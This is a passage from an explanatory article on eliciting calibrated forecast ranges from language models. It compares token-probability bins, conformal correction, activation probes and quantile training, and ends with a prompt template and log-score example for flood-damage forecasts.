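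For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tried a method that resembles Haran's bins. They had the model answer with a single exponent and read the probability it assigned to each possible one. They then collected the most likely exponents until their total probability passed the target, and used the lowest and highest as the range. The interval scores in this table are penalties, so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row:

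| Target | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, stated and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Token probabilities improved coverage at every level but made the interval score worse at 90%. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would have chosen the wrong method for that level. The methods also differed in reasoning as well as format. GPT-4o-mini could reason briefly before stating a range, but it had no room to do so with the token method, which used the first token of a bare number.

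The best scores came from correcting the stated ranges afterwards with a method called conformal prediction. The researchers took questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range, counting distances for answers inside it as negative. With 500 questions and a 90% target, the method widens every new range at both ends by the 451st smallest distance. If that distance were two powers of ten, a range from 10³ to 10⁵ would become 10¹ to 10⁷.

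Coverage then came close to the target for all the models in the main test. The method guarantees this on average if the new questions are like the old ones. But it widens every range by the same number of powers of ten, so it can't be used to tell which questions a model is least certain about. Hobor and colleagues multiplied the widths by a common factor instead, which preserves the differences between a model's wide and narrow ranges.

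Such corrections may work less well for people. In the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Jon Baron comments that no mathematical method will consistently fix people's ranges because the problem is psychological, but he thinks some psychological techniques might help a lot.

Epstein and colleagues' explanation for the models' narrow ranges resembles the one for people's. They suggest that each time a model answers, it uses only a random slice of the distribution it could have inferred. A 90% range from one slice is too narrow, and because the slices differ, the ranges vary between answers. If the theory is right, an evaluator could ask many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. They prove that this would recover the full 90% range under their assumptions, but they report no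 scores for this method.

### Quantiles from inside a model

Another approach estimates a range from the model's activations instead of asking the model for one. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, by Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, describes a small program, called a probe, that does this for Llama-2-7B before the model writes a number. The model's task was to continue a series of numbers. For each of seven quantiles, one part of the probe estimates the order of magnitude and another estimates the value within it. This split keeps large numbers from dominating the probe's training.

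The probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own sampled answers on artificial data. On real datasets it hadn't been trained on, they contained 82%, or 68% if the probe had been trained only on artificial data. Because the probe predicts the model's answers, its ranges will be too narrow if those answers vary too little. The probe's main benefit is speed. A version that predicted only the average did about as well at forecasting the next number in a series as averaging 20 to 25 of the model's answers.

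Training a model to output quantiles uses real outcomes. Vedula and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to give 200 quantiles for the prices of Amazon products, used cars and boats. On average, the share of prices below a quantile differed from the intended share by 4 to 8 percentage points. A simpler method, which used the prices of similar items, was off by only 1 point for Amazon products, but its 95% ranges were about six times as wide as the price, while Mistral's were slightly narrower than the price.

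The median of the 200 quantiles was also a better single estimate than the output of a version trained to give one number:

| Average error as a share of the price | Trained on one number | Trained on quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 20.8% | 16.9% |
| Used cars | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Boats | 24.0% | 21.2% |

Some of this advantage may come from the training loss rather than the format. The single-number version minimized squared error, which is more sensitive to outliers than the quantile loss. A version trained only on the median would show how much the other 199 quantiles helped.

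A forecaster can use one set of quantiles to answer questions about both chance and size. If the 80% quantile of a boat's price is $50,000, the chance of a higher price is 20%. The two answers are consistent because they come from the same distribution, although both could be wrong. This approach needs many known outcomes (500,000 training examples for Amazon products and 8,000 for boats), so it is hard to use for rare events.

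### Coverage, coherence and confusion

A question format can improve coverage, make a forecaster's answers more consistent with one another, or reduce the confusion of chance with size. Most of the studies in this section measured coverage, and improving coverage doesn't necessarily help with the other two.

Whether a forecaster's answers are consistent depends on which questions they answer together. Someone might give $0 to $2 million as a 90% range for flood damage, and separately give a 15% chance of damage above $5 million. These can't both be right, because only 10% of the probability lies outside the range. Having the forecaster divide 100% among separate ranges of damage prevents this contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar, and Filbry and colleagues, found that asking related questions in one prompt also helps.

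A coherent forecast can still confuse chance with size. If a forecaster raises the chance of a flood from 20% to 30% only because the flood would be more destructive, the stated chance and size are still consistent with each other. The weather forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam could show severity in a separate column, but they still chose higher likelihood rows for severe impacts. Separate answers make this confusion easier to detect but don't necessarily prevent it.

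The evidence that format matters for language models is mixed, even for accuracy. Renda and colleagues found that changing the format made no important difference for two models, so bins might help models less than they help people.

### A prompt template

The prompt below combines a two-part answer with bins. The words in italics are for the flood example and would change with the question.

| Part of the prompt | Evidence |
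|---|---|
| "Forecast *the cost of flood damage in the town*, in *dollars*, from *1 January to 31 December*, according to *the council's accounts*." | No test of the wording, but evaluators need these details to score the answer |
| "What is the probability of *a flood that causes any damage*?" | Researchers have tested models on many yes-or-no questions, but not on whether asking this first reduces confusion |
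| "Now suppose that *such a flood* happens. Give the probability of each range: *under $1 million, $1–5 million, over $5 million*. The total must be 100%." | Bins improved coverage in people, but those experiments didn't use "if it happens" questions or models |
| "Allow for how much the actual outcome could vary, not just for uncertainty about the average." | No test; it addresses the mix-up between confidence and prediction intervals |
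| "Answer both questions in the same reply." | Asking related questions together made models' answers much more coherent |

The prompt asks for the probability of each bin, and the evaluator calculates any average or 90% range from those probabilities, because Goldstein and Rothschild found this more accurate than asking for such numbers directly, at least for people. The bins should cover every possible value and be narrow enough to distinguish the outcomes that matter. If the model has answered many similar questions before, the evaluator can also correct its ranges, which FermiEval supports.

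The forecaster from the start of this section would answer 20% to the first question, then 20.5%, 65.6% and 13.9% for the three ranges. Multiplying the first answer by a range's percentage gives the overall chance of damage in that range. For damage above $5 million, that is 0.2 × 13.9%, or about 2.8%.

This format also lets evaluators grade chance and size separately. If a flood causes $3 million of damage, the logarithmic score is

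−ln(0.2 × 0.656) = −ln(0.2) − ln(0.656) = 1.61 + 0.42 = 2.03

The 1.61 is the penalty for the chance of a flood, and the 0.42 is the penalty for the size of the damage. If no flood happens, the penalty is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, all of it for the chance. Evaluators can grade the size only on flood years without creating the forecaster's dilemma. Grading an ordinary forecast that way would reward forecasters for reporting what they expect if a flood happens, but here the question asks for that. Evaluators still have to grade the chance over every year.
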